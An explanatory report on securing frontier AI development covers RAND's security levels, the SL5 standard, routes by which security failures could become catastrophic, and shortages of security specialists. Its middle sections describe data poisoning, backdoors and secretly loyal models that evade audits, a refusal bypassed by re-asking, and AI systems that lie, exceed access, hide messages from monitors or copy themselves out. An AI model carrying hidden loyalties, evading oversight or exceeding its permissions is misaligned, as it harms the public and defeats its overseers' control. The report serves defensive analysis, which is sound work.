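# Which security specialisms are most scarce for reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and why

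## What has to be protected in frontier AI development, and from whom?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Securing their work is a young field that takes most of its methods from ordinary information security. It covers the finished model and the data, software, chips, buildings and people needed to make it. No single expert masters all of this, so the work is divided into specialisms, each with its own training and tools. A person who tests chips for tampering may know little about vetting staff or defending a network.

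*AI security*, by career advisers at 80,000 Hours, describes a general shortage of people in the field, most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. That claim is hard to judge without knowing what needs protection and who might attack it, because a defence that stops a teenager with a stolen password may be useless against a foreign intelligence service.

Security practitioners judge a system by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when its owner needs it. The corresponding attacks are theft, tampering and disruption, and a developer has to consider them at almost every step of AI development.

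### From training data to deployment

Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have no exclusive control over it, as the research organisation RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. An attacker gains comparatively little by stealing such data but can gain a great deal by altering it. In a poisoning attack, someone plants material in the data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. According to 80,000 Hours, this could create a hidden trigger (a backdoor) that sets off harmful behaviour, worsen the model's performance on particular inputs, or instil a "secret loyalty" that makes the model work persistently towards the attacker's goals. An attacker can also delay a training run by corrupting or deleting the data.

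The codebases of leading AI labs can reach billions of lines, according to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, lists what surrounds the code: developers' own machines, email and chat, code repositories, the computers that collect training data, and outside libraries with their own maintainers and servers. A flaw or a planted backdoor in any of these can give an attacker a way in.

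Code also contains algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold efficiency gain per year. A rival who steals these techniques skips the years of work behind them. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so an employee can take them out of the building without copying a file.

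The code runs on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs. A chip can leak secrets through a side channel, which is unintended information such as its power use or the timing of its operations. Someone who handles the chip between the factory and the data centre can also alter it. Designers respond with a root of trust, a protected component that holds the chip's secret keys and anchors its other security checks. The chip can use those keys to sign an attestation, a statement about its identity and the software it is running. Some accelerators also offer confidential computing, hardware isolation that keeps data unreadable to the machine's owner or operator while the chip processes it. A developer with a single source for a component can also lose that source. Nevo wants the US government to map such dependencies from manufacturing through to deployment.

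RAND cites an estimate that one accelerator would need thousands of years to train a model such as GPT-4. Developers therefore connect many accelerators into a training cluster, with fast links between the chips, management software that assigns the work, and a building that supplies power and cooling. An intruder in the management software could reach every machine it controls, and might copy the model or choose to sabotage it instead. In *Security*, a talk about data centres, Thiergart (2025) describes gradual, covert sabotage that is very hard to detect and leaves a project with an underperforming model and wasted resources. In her view, this danger remains even if a rival state has caught up and has nothing left to steal.

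The cluster produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run or alter the model. RAND concentrated on weights because they embody everything that went into making it. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) at 2024 prices. By then, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked and could not be recovered.

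Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data, here usually model weights, out of a protected system. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so their transfer is much easier to notice than a leaked idea. But many people want to use the weights, so they have to be protected in several settings. RAND counts five: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. A thief needs only one badly guarded copy in any of them. An attacker who can modify the stored weights, not just read them, may change how the model behaves without taking anything.

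In deployment, customers usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. The API has to stay online, so the developer cannot protect the model by cutting off outside access. Attackers can send the model many prompts and train a copy on its answers (distillation), or write prompts that bypass its safeguards (jailbreaks). They can also obtain somebody else's access key, or overload the service until it fails.

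### RAND's five security levels

Most companies defend against people who want money. Frontier AI developers may also be targets for states, because theft or tampering could contribute to catastrophic harm. Here, that means mass casualties, war, a seizure of power or a lasting loss of human control, as opposed to fraud, outages or leaked customer data. RAND designed its scale so that developers and governments could match protection to the attacker they have in mind.

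RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. The experts helped to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, each matched to a security level. As a starting rule, the report placed the defence against an attack in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. Each level also includes all the measures from lower levels.

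- SL1 should stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack at random.
- SL2 should stop most professional but opportunistic attempts, such as those of individual criminals or of capable groups making a moderate or untargeted effort.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
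- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than 100 of them a year.
- SL5 should stop most of the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so.

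Eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for the attackers that SL1 to SL3 are meant to stop, but feasible for those at SL4 or SL5. A company can therefore be good at keeping out criminals without ever having considered these eight attacks. Some attacks also cost states less. An analyst might price an attack through a web browser at $500,000, the cost of buying or developing a suitable flaw, but a state that already has a stock of such flaws pays far less for each further use. Some of these flaws will be zero-days, which the software's maker has not yet found or fixed. RAND therefore assumes that any single barrier may fail, and asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, its benchmark also moves protections at the most critical points from software into hardware.

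The security levels are best read as a ranking of effort that is reliable at the bottom and contested at the top. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against everybody, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND presents its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The scale also originally covered only the theft of weights, not tampering or disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since built a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, with 44 attack routes. A developer can be at different levels on the two scales, and they give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights. Protecting insights at the upper levels may disrupt work more, because it restricts who can talk to whom and about what.

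### The SL5 attacker and the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest attacker in more detail. Its operations are comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also draw on state infrastructure and access built up over decades. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario study of AI progress, gives nearly the same figures for RAND's top class of attacker. A budget of $1 billion is $1 million per person, which salaries and overheads could use up within a few years. The budget therefore understates the attacker's resources, because the infrastructure existed before the operation began.

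Such an effort makes sense only for a very valuable target. Thiergart and colleagues assume a developer close to automating AI research, whose best models are more valuable for speeding up internal research than for serving customers. They want to protect the most capable models, the research and software behind them, the inputs that an attacker could poison and the outputs that a rival could learn from. Their scope is wider than RAND's because it includes integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. They also treat a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to that threat, although many defences against states would also work against it.

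The document is a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a machine-security lead who signs as Guy. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 inside the Institute for Security and Technology, and they drew on about 100 technical participants from AI labs, government and data-centre companies. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though none of them necessarily endorses the whole text.

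The architecture has five streams. The network stream cuts the most sensitive systems off from outside networks, and the physical stream adapts US construction rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The machine stream includes accelerators that can protect a model even when the computer around them is compromised. The personnel stream vets and monitors staff according to what they can access. The supply-chain stream covers components, suppliers and incoming data. Developers must screen that data for poisoning, although the paper concedes that no existing filter is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

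Version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staff programmes. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028/2029, with a developer able to adopt it within six months of deciding to. It does not ask anyone to operate at SL5 today. It reasons that nobody can redesign a chip or rebuild a data centre in six months, so the slow work has to start before the need is certain. Some foundational questions remain open, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government powers.

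### Where developers' security stands

The available estimates of developers' security are mostly old, and they were guesses when they were made. Ladish estimated in February 2024 that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought the most advanced might be doing some SL4 work, while a few labs had much weaker protection, and added that no one states these levels publicly. Both estimates are too old to be a good guide to security in late 2026.

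Developers' published policies are of limited help here. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that every policy it studied commits the developer to protecting weights more strongly as models become more dangerous. But these commitments can be very loose. In 2025, Nevo objected that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

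Security levels with similar names can cover different attackers, and a company can change which attackers its own level covers. Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels, and its ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Anthropic was applying ASL-3 measures, including protection of the weights, to its model Claude Opus 4. The same month, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so ASL-3 required less on this point. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of the policy now requires security against insider threats, and Anthropic recommends that the industry extend this up to and including the chief executive.

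In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw, obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was accessible for about two weeks without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or entered the core networks. But the route, which ran through a supplier, had been open for several weeks.

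The second disclosure is in the 186-page risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for continuous monitoring of sensitive interactions with the weights. Monitoring how staff use a model is not quite the same as monitoring who can copy it, so the gap does not prove that SL3 is unmet, but it is a reason not to assume that SL3 is already complete. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, since a company that published less would look better.

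Assessments from outside the companies are consistent with this. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which are fairly ordinary precautions. The evidence is firmer at the top of the scale. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial accelerators still fell short of what SL5 requires. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated description of the task force from the Institute for Security and Technology, forecasts that on the default path SL5 will probably come too late for the automation of AI research. Most likely, the leading developers have the basics in place, their progress through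 SL3 and SL4 is uneven and hard to check from outside, and none has reached SL5.

### The specialisms, and two kinds of verification

Going further up the scale takes people with specialist skills, and each step from data to deployment needs a different mix of them. Infrastructure security protects the networks, servers, management software and facilities on which developers train and run models. Hardware security covers the chips, and cryptography covers the mathematics of keys, encryption and signatures. Personnel security includes vetting, dealing with insider threats and protecting staff from spies. Supply-chain security covers everything that arrives from outside, including data.

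| Step | Main dangers | Specialisms most involved |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning | Supply-chain security |
| Code and algorithmic insights | Leaks by staff, hostile or faulty libraries | Personnel security, supply-chain security, formal verification |
| Accelerators | Tampering, side channels | Hardware security, supply-chain security, cryptography |
| Training cluster | Intrusion, sabotage | Infrastructure security, hardware security |
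| Stored weights | Exfiltration, alteration | Infrastructure security, cryptography, personnel security |
| Deployment | Stolen access, distillation, outages | Infrastructure security, cryptography |
| All steps, as seen by an outside inspector | Secret breach of agreed rules | Compliance verification, hardware security, cryptography |

"Verification" has two meanings in this field. Compliance verification means checking that a developer or a state keeps to agreed rules on AI, for instance that nobody is secretly training a model above a permitted size. 80,000 Hours mentions chips that can prove their identity and location to a registry, and packaging that reveals tampering. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification. RAND lists it at SL5 for key hardware components, where a single design error could undo the other protections. When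 career advisers report a shortage in "verification", they mostly mean compliance verification, and they mention experts in formal verification separately.

Suppose that two states agree to limit AI training, and that engineers prove a piece of monitoring software correct. When checking a data centre in the other country, an inspector can rely on that proof only if the machines there are known to be running the same software, unmodified, on chips that report accurately. Formal verification supplies the proof, but establishing these other facts requires attestation, hardware that resists tampering by a hostile owner, and inspectors who know how a state might try to cheat.

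## Which security failures could be catastrophic rather than merely costly?

Most security failures only cost money. A company loses customer records or a few days of service, pays for the repair and carries on. A few failures could be catastrophic. 80,000 Hours says that most of the worst outcomes from AI follow from a security failure, but in its career guide it mostly asserts the steps between failure and catastrophe without testing them.

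Security failures could lead to catastrophe by four routes. An attacker could steal a model's weights and run the model without its safeguards. An attacker could also secretly alter a model to serve the attacker. Rival states could race to develop AI because neither can check whether the other is holding back. Finally, an AI system could act outside its authorised limits because the systems around it are too weak to stop it.

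A route leads to catastrophe only if every step on it happens. If a route has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing the route is only 33%. A detailed story can therefore seem more likely than it is. But an improbable route can still matter, because even a 1% chance of mass casualties would justify a lot of security work.

### Stolen weights, run without safeguards

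To cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, a thief has to copy them, run the model on other hardware, remove its safeguards, gain an ability that was out of reach without it, and use that ability for mass harm before anyone can prepare. RAND's list of 38 attacks includes many ways to copy the weights, and running a model costs far less than training one.

The evidence on removing safeguards comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer can monitor users, filter their requests and ban them only while it controls access to the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control. Someone who has the weights can also often easily reverse any refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.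 DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the models AISI tested, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A thief has the same access as someone who downloads an open model, so safeguards should be about as easy to remove from stolen weights. Some closed developers may train refusals more thoroughly, which would make removal harder but probably not prevent it.

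It is harder to say how much a stolen model would add to an attacker's abilities. AISI built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in these tests, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A GLM-5.2 run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the test is weak evidence of how a model would do against a well-guarded power grid. Stronger closed models already existed when GLM-5.2 came out. Two months earlier, in April 2026, AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These results cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities, which would include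 help with biological weapons.

Whether the theft of a model leads to catastrophe depends on who steals it. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that theft makes malicious or incautious actors more likely to be the first to deploy transformative AI. Incautious thieves deserve more attention than they usually get. A state could steal a model for ordinary economic reasons, run it without its developer's monitoring, and cause an accident.

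Thieves use much the same methods to steal customer data as to steal an AI model's weights, getting in through a phishing email, an unpatched server or an employee with a grudge. Leaked records lead to fraud and embarrassment, sometimes for millions of people, but what a thief can do with them is limited by what they contain, whereas anyone who holds stolen weights can use the model to do new work.

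### Models altered to serve an attacker

An attacker may gain more by changing a model than by copying it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) divide such tampering into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. They consider a political slant the least worrying kind of subversion, because ordinary testing finds it fairly easily. A backdoor is more serious, since the model behaves normally until something triggers it. The most serious kind is a secret loyalty, where the model is loyal to one person or organisation and hides this from everyone else.

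Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes backdoors from secret loyalties on two scales. The first is what prompts the model to act, which ranges from a fixed trigger to the model's continuous evaluation of whether the moment is right. The second is what the model does, which ranges from a single prepared action to whatever it predicts will help its principal. A simple backdoor is at the low end of both scales, and the most dangerous loyalties are near the top.

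Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company by phishing and study how it filters its training data. They fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filter. The next coding model learns to introduce subtle flaws, but only when it recognises American software, and rarely enough that the flaws look like ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies adopt the code, and the attackers use the flaws to take control of financial, military and industrial systems. When the company discovers the problem nine months later, nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so years of software have to be rewritten.

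Some forms of training-data poisoning are already possible. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed malicious text in public repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 poisoned documents could put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number needed barely changed with model size, so an attacker may not need many more documents to backdoor a larger one, although frontier models are far larger than those in the experiment.

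Secret loyalties take more work to train into a model than simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first deliberate examples in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, training three small open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The models learned to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. They did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met both conditions. They misfired in at most 1 in 40 conversations when the user's views did not fit, and in at most 1 in 100 when the politician was a different one. A simple backdoor, trained the same way for comparison, worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples.

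Lamerton and Roger then tried to catch the models by questioning them, starting their answers for them and using an automated auditing agent. None of the hand-written tests worked unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best method, direct questioning, exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts, and in most cases far fewer. Checking the training data was more promising. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, another AI model gave its highest suspicion score to three of 100 sampled conversations, one of which was poisoned. But the 250 documents in the Anthropic experiment would be a far smaller share of a frontier model's training data, so a monitor would have to search through far more clean text to find them. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker might write poisoned data that looks harmless.

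These are narrow loyalties in small models, and they became less reliable when the conversation differed from the training examples. The attacker also had full control over the final stage of training. *Secretly Loyal AIs* notes that someone could poison public data without access to the company, but would probably achieve only a basic backdoor. A sophisticated loyalty is therefore more likely to come from an insider, or from an intruder who has reached the training systems.

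According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions held at once. The attacker must be able to train in the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to do serious harm. The training condition is already met or nearly met, according to the essay. Concealment is the least certain, because developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and can deny it private channels. The essay's forecast is that the capability condition will be met once AI systems can do AI research without human help, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it trains. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes how a line of such models might seize power for a hidden principal. Nobody has shown that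 a loyalty would survive being passed from one model to the next, or even the months of further training that a frontier model normally receives.

Defenders have some advantages too. The same essay estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority principals, mostly political leaders and AI executives, so an auditor could test a model for loyalty to each of them. The results from Lamerton and Roger give this idea some support, since an auditor with a 17% success rate per attempt should see about five successes in 30 attempts. But in models whose poisoned data had been diluted with ordinary conversations, the best rate was one success in 30 attempts, and most tests found nothing.

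Most manipulation of AI models is much less serious. A customer might use carefully written text, as a poisoner does, to get a shop's chatbot to promise an absurd discount, but this affects only one conversation, and the shop can read the transcript. Some cases fall in between. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People noticed this, and it may not have been an attack, but it shows that a widely used model can favour one person.

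### Races that nobody can check

The third route is a failure of verification between states, which can lead to catastrophe without any theft or tampering. Suppose two states would both like to slow the development of dangerous AI, but neither can see what the other is training, and each suspects the other of continuing in secret. Both carry on and spend less time on testing so as not to fall behind, and eventually one deploys a system it cannot control or uses its AI to start a war. 80,000 Hours applies this to the United States and China, and argues that a treaty will be very hard to reach if the signatories cannot confirm what the others are building and running.

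Two states that both prefer an agreement on restraint may still race if they don't trust each other to comply. Suppose each values mutual restraint at 10 points, racing while the other holds back at 8, a race between both at 3, and holding back alone at 0. If a state believes that its rival will comply with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.6. Inspectors could make the agreement work just by raising each state's confidence in the other above that level.

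The result changes if racing alone is worth 12 points, because a state then does better by cheating no matter how much it trusts its rival. Inspection can then help only if it detects cheating early enough for the other state to respond and remove the advantage. Compliance verification can therefore remove one obstacle for states that already want restraint, but it cannot make them want it.

Weak security can also speed up a race directly. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected theft to make races less stable and lead to hasty deployment, with too little time for alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and reliability checks. A leading developer that expects theft has less reason to use its lead for careful testing, since the lead may not last. Zabel and Muehlhauser also suggested that cryptography might let one AI project prove to another how it is using its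 computing power without revealing its other secrets.

This route has the least technical evidence behind it. No experiment can show that two governments would stop racing if they could check each other, and they might have other reasons to continue, such as commercial advantage or fear of a third country. A state might tamper with records to hide a training run, much as a supplier, on a smaller scale, might falsify records to pass a security audit. But the supplier's customer can cancel the contract or go to court, while no court can reliably settle one state's suspicions about another.

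### AI systems that exceed their limits

An AI system may also become the attacker. Developers give AI systems access to computers so that they can do useful work. A system that pursues an unintended goal, or uses forbidden means to complete a legitimate task, could exploit excessive permissions or a security flaw to act beyond what its overseers can track. In the worst case, it copies itself elsewhere or interferes with the training of its successors, and people permanently lose control.

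The 80,000 Hours guide points out that models have already lied about their plans and accessed systems without authorisation. It also explains that monitoring designed for employees may not be enough, because an AI system can have wider access than any single member of staff, work faster than people can intervene, and hide messages to other systems in ordinary-looking text. How serious this risk becomes depends on the goals and abilities of future models, which experts disagree about. But good security helps whatever the cause, since access controls stop a confused system as well as a hostile one.

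Ordinary automation fails for similar reasons. A maintenance script with too many permissions might delete a database, and the company would lose a day restoring it from backup. The script does not try to regain access after someone revokes it.

### What changes the scale

The techniques in these pairs are similar, so the difference in scale must come from something else, such as the chance of recovery. A company can replace a stolen password, and a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. According to 80,000 Hours, the US government forced Anthropic to disable its public model Fable a few days after its release in 2026. Such an order would not work on a stolen copy, because the thief can duplicate it and run it in secret. An altered model is easier to withdraw than a stolen one, but the code it has written and the decisions it has influenced remain.

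The danger also depends on the attacker's aims. A criminal usually wants money soon and reveals the attack by demanding a ransom, whereas a state can wait for years. Nevo gives the example of backdoors planted for use in a war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. States have sabotaged important technology before. Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet, malware aimed at a nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. They think comparable sabotage of AI is unlikely at current levels of capability, but expect this to change if AI becomes central to developing weapons.

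Finally, a few models serve a very large number of people. In 2025, Google and Microsoft claimed that AI was writing as much as 30% of their code, and Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. One alteration to a popular model could reach all its users with the next update. A faulty update to ordinary software can spread just as widely, but people notice when their computers stop working, whereas a model with a hidden backdoor seems to work normally.

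The danger comes from combining these features with a model that can do great harm. No single feature is enough, since a leaked photograph can't be recalled either, and states steal many secrets without causing a disaster.

### Does the open-weight lag make theft pointless?

Stealing a model gains an attacker little if a free one will soon be as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it measured each day's lag from the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open one. The lag rose to six months if the open model had to score higher to count as having caught up.

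Epoch says the true gap may be larger than its estimate of four months, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. But that comparison may overstate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside providers that can make them perform worse.

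Estimates for hacking are similar. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The two used different tests, so the later figure does not necessarily mean the lag has grown since mid-2026.

A few months can help defenders a lot. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, during which people with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before similar models become available without safeguards. Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos and used the time to work with a small number of partners on repairing critical infrastructure. If someone steals the weights on the first day, defenders lose that time. A thief may also take a model that the developer has not released, so the measured lag would understate what the thief gains. Developers of open models may also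 fall further behind or decide not to publish a dangerous model.

Even so, the objection weakens the argument for protecting weights. If open models reach a dangerous capability four months later, good security at the leading company delays access to it by only four months. Whether that delay is worth the expense depends on how people use the time and whether governments limit the release of dangerous open models. The objection has little force against the other three routes. For example, someone who puts a backdoor into the most popular coding model gains access to its users, which they couldn't get by downloading an open model.

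### Can any defence hold?

The most capable states may be able to breach an AI developer's security whatever the developer does. Nevo wrote in 2025 that the US would be years away from being able to protect AI systems from such states, even if its national security depended on it tomorrow. Chaver, of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists cost and human persuasion among the reasons the problem might be intractable.

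This is a good reason not to promise too much, but a weaker reason to give up, because most attackers are not the most capable states. A defence that fails against a top-priority operation can still stop hundreds of lesser ones. Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants the strongest protections to be ready before anyone has to deploy them. He suggests starting with small, highly secure facilities that can run models but not train them. These could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training. Nobody has yet used the full resources of a state to try to protect a frontier model against the strongest attackers, so optimists and pessimists are both partly guessing. If such protection proves impossible, states will have to rely more on treaties and deterrence, and a treaty would need its own specialists to check compliance.

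A similar objection, which Chaver mentions, is that a truly superintelligent AI would evade any protection, so only alignment is worth working on. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* accepts that such a system might get past any monitoring. But AI systems will probably not go from harmless to unstoppable in one step. There may be a period when they are dangerous but still containable, and good security during that period would give alignment researchers more time and evidence. Chaver sees security as most important if alignment is still unsolved when AI becomes dangerous. The objection also omits human attackers, who are a problem today whatever happens with superintelligence.

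### Could better security make things worse?

Chaver also raises the possibility that better security could concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive strike, although she does not develop either point. Power could become concentrated if a company keeps spies out by allowing only a handful of people near its best model. Fewer people could then notice if those few, including the chief executive, misused it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies such insiders as the greatest concern, because senior executives and technical leaders can bypass security and monitoring.

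A company can answer this objection by building security that also restrains its own executives. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter and programmes against insider threats, and a company could require several people to approve any change to a model. These measures cost more than keeping outsiders out, and the executives who would have to pay for them are the people they restrain. A company may well build security that leaves its executives unrestrained, and the objection would then still apply.

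The objection that better security could provoke a pre-emptive strike is harder to answer. A state that can steal its rival's progress has less reason to fear being left behind. If theft becomes impossible, it might attack the rival's data centre while it still can. Compliance verification could reduce that fear by showing what the rival is doing, but the rival would have to agree to it, and good security is likely to arrive well before any such agreement. There is little evidence on how states would react.

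Espionage can even lower risk. A government that learns its competitor is far behind has less reason to rush, and spies can give some idea of whether a rival is keeping an informal promise. They can learn this without copying the rival's weights. However, they may also report that the competitor is ahead, which could speed up the race. Proper inspection would be more reliable and would not leave a dangerous model in the spy's hands, but it requires an agreement. Without one, espionage may be the only source of reassurance, and perfect secrecy would remove it.

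### Which links rest on judgement

The case that a security failure could be catastrophic is strongest on what an attacker can do to a model, because other people can check and repeat those results. Anyone who holds the weights can remove many of the safeguards, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Researchers have also trained small models to hide a narrow loyalty from outside tests.

The later links depend much more on judgement about questions such as how much a stolen model would add to what a terrorist group or state can already do, whether a secret loyalty would survive across model generations, and how soon an AI system could escape human control. New tests can reduce this uncertainty, but probably not until models are close to being dangerous, and some of the security work takes years. The political links may never be testable in advance.

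These differences affect which specialists look most necessary. Someone who doubts that verification would stop a race between states has less reason to train inspectors. They can still accept the case for infrastructure security, which protects against stolen weights, altered models and AI systems that exceed their limits.

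## How is scarcity measured, and which specialisms come out shortest?

A skill can be essential for preventing a catastrophe and still be easy to hire, so knowing where the danger lies does not show which specialists are scarce. People who report a shortage also mean different things by it. Four meanings are common:

- **Unfilled posts.** Employers want to hire and cannot find suitable people at the pay they offer.
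- **Few people working on a problem.** Hardly anyone does the work, whether or not anyone is hiring for it.
- **Few people able to do the work.** The skill is rare in the whole workforce and takes years to learn.
- **Few people relative to the harm at stake.** The number may not be small in itself, but it is small for a danger of that size.

A specialism can be scarce in one of these ways and not in the others. A problem that only three people work on may have no unfilled posts, because no employer has created any. A company that doubles in size may have dozens of unfilled posts for work that thousands of people can do. Two hundred people may be enough for a problem that could cost a company a week's revenue, but far too few for one that could start a war.

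The remedy depends on the kind of scarcity. If enough able people exist, an employer can fill posts by paying more or recruiting faster. If nobody has created the posts, a funder or a government has to pay for them first. If very few people have the skill, employers who raise pay mostly take staff from each other until new people finish training. We cannot tell from a headcount whether there are too few people for the harm at stake, because that depends on how likely and serious the harm is.

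### From a failed search to a ranking of specialisms

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert. This person would advise the organisations it funded, judge which protective measures were feasible, and help build a field of security experts concerned with global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy had still not filled the role in June 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about the search. Senior security professionals had told them it was a "seller's market", in which talented people could choose between interesting jobs that paid six or seven figures.

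Only two of the seven reasons Zabel and Muehlhauser gave for the difficulty of filling the post concern the labour market. The other five concern Open Philanthropy itself. The job was unconventional and would bring little prestige among security professionals. It combined tasks that did not match any recognised job profile. Open Philanthropy's staff knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and they were wary of giving a new person access to sensitive information. As a funder, Open Philanthropy also worried that its grantees would feel obliged to work with whomever it hired. A large technology company would have few of these problems, so the failed search is weak evidence that few people could have done the job. Because the post was for a generalist, the search also does not show which specialism is scarcest.

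Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that there was demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in work on global catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75.

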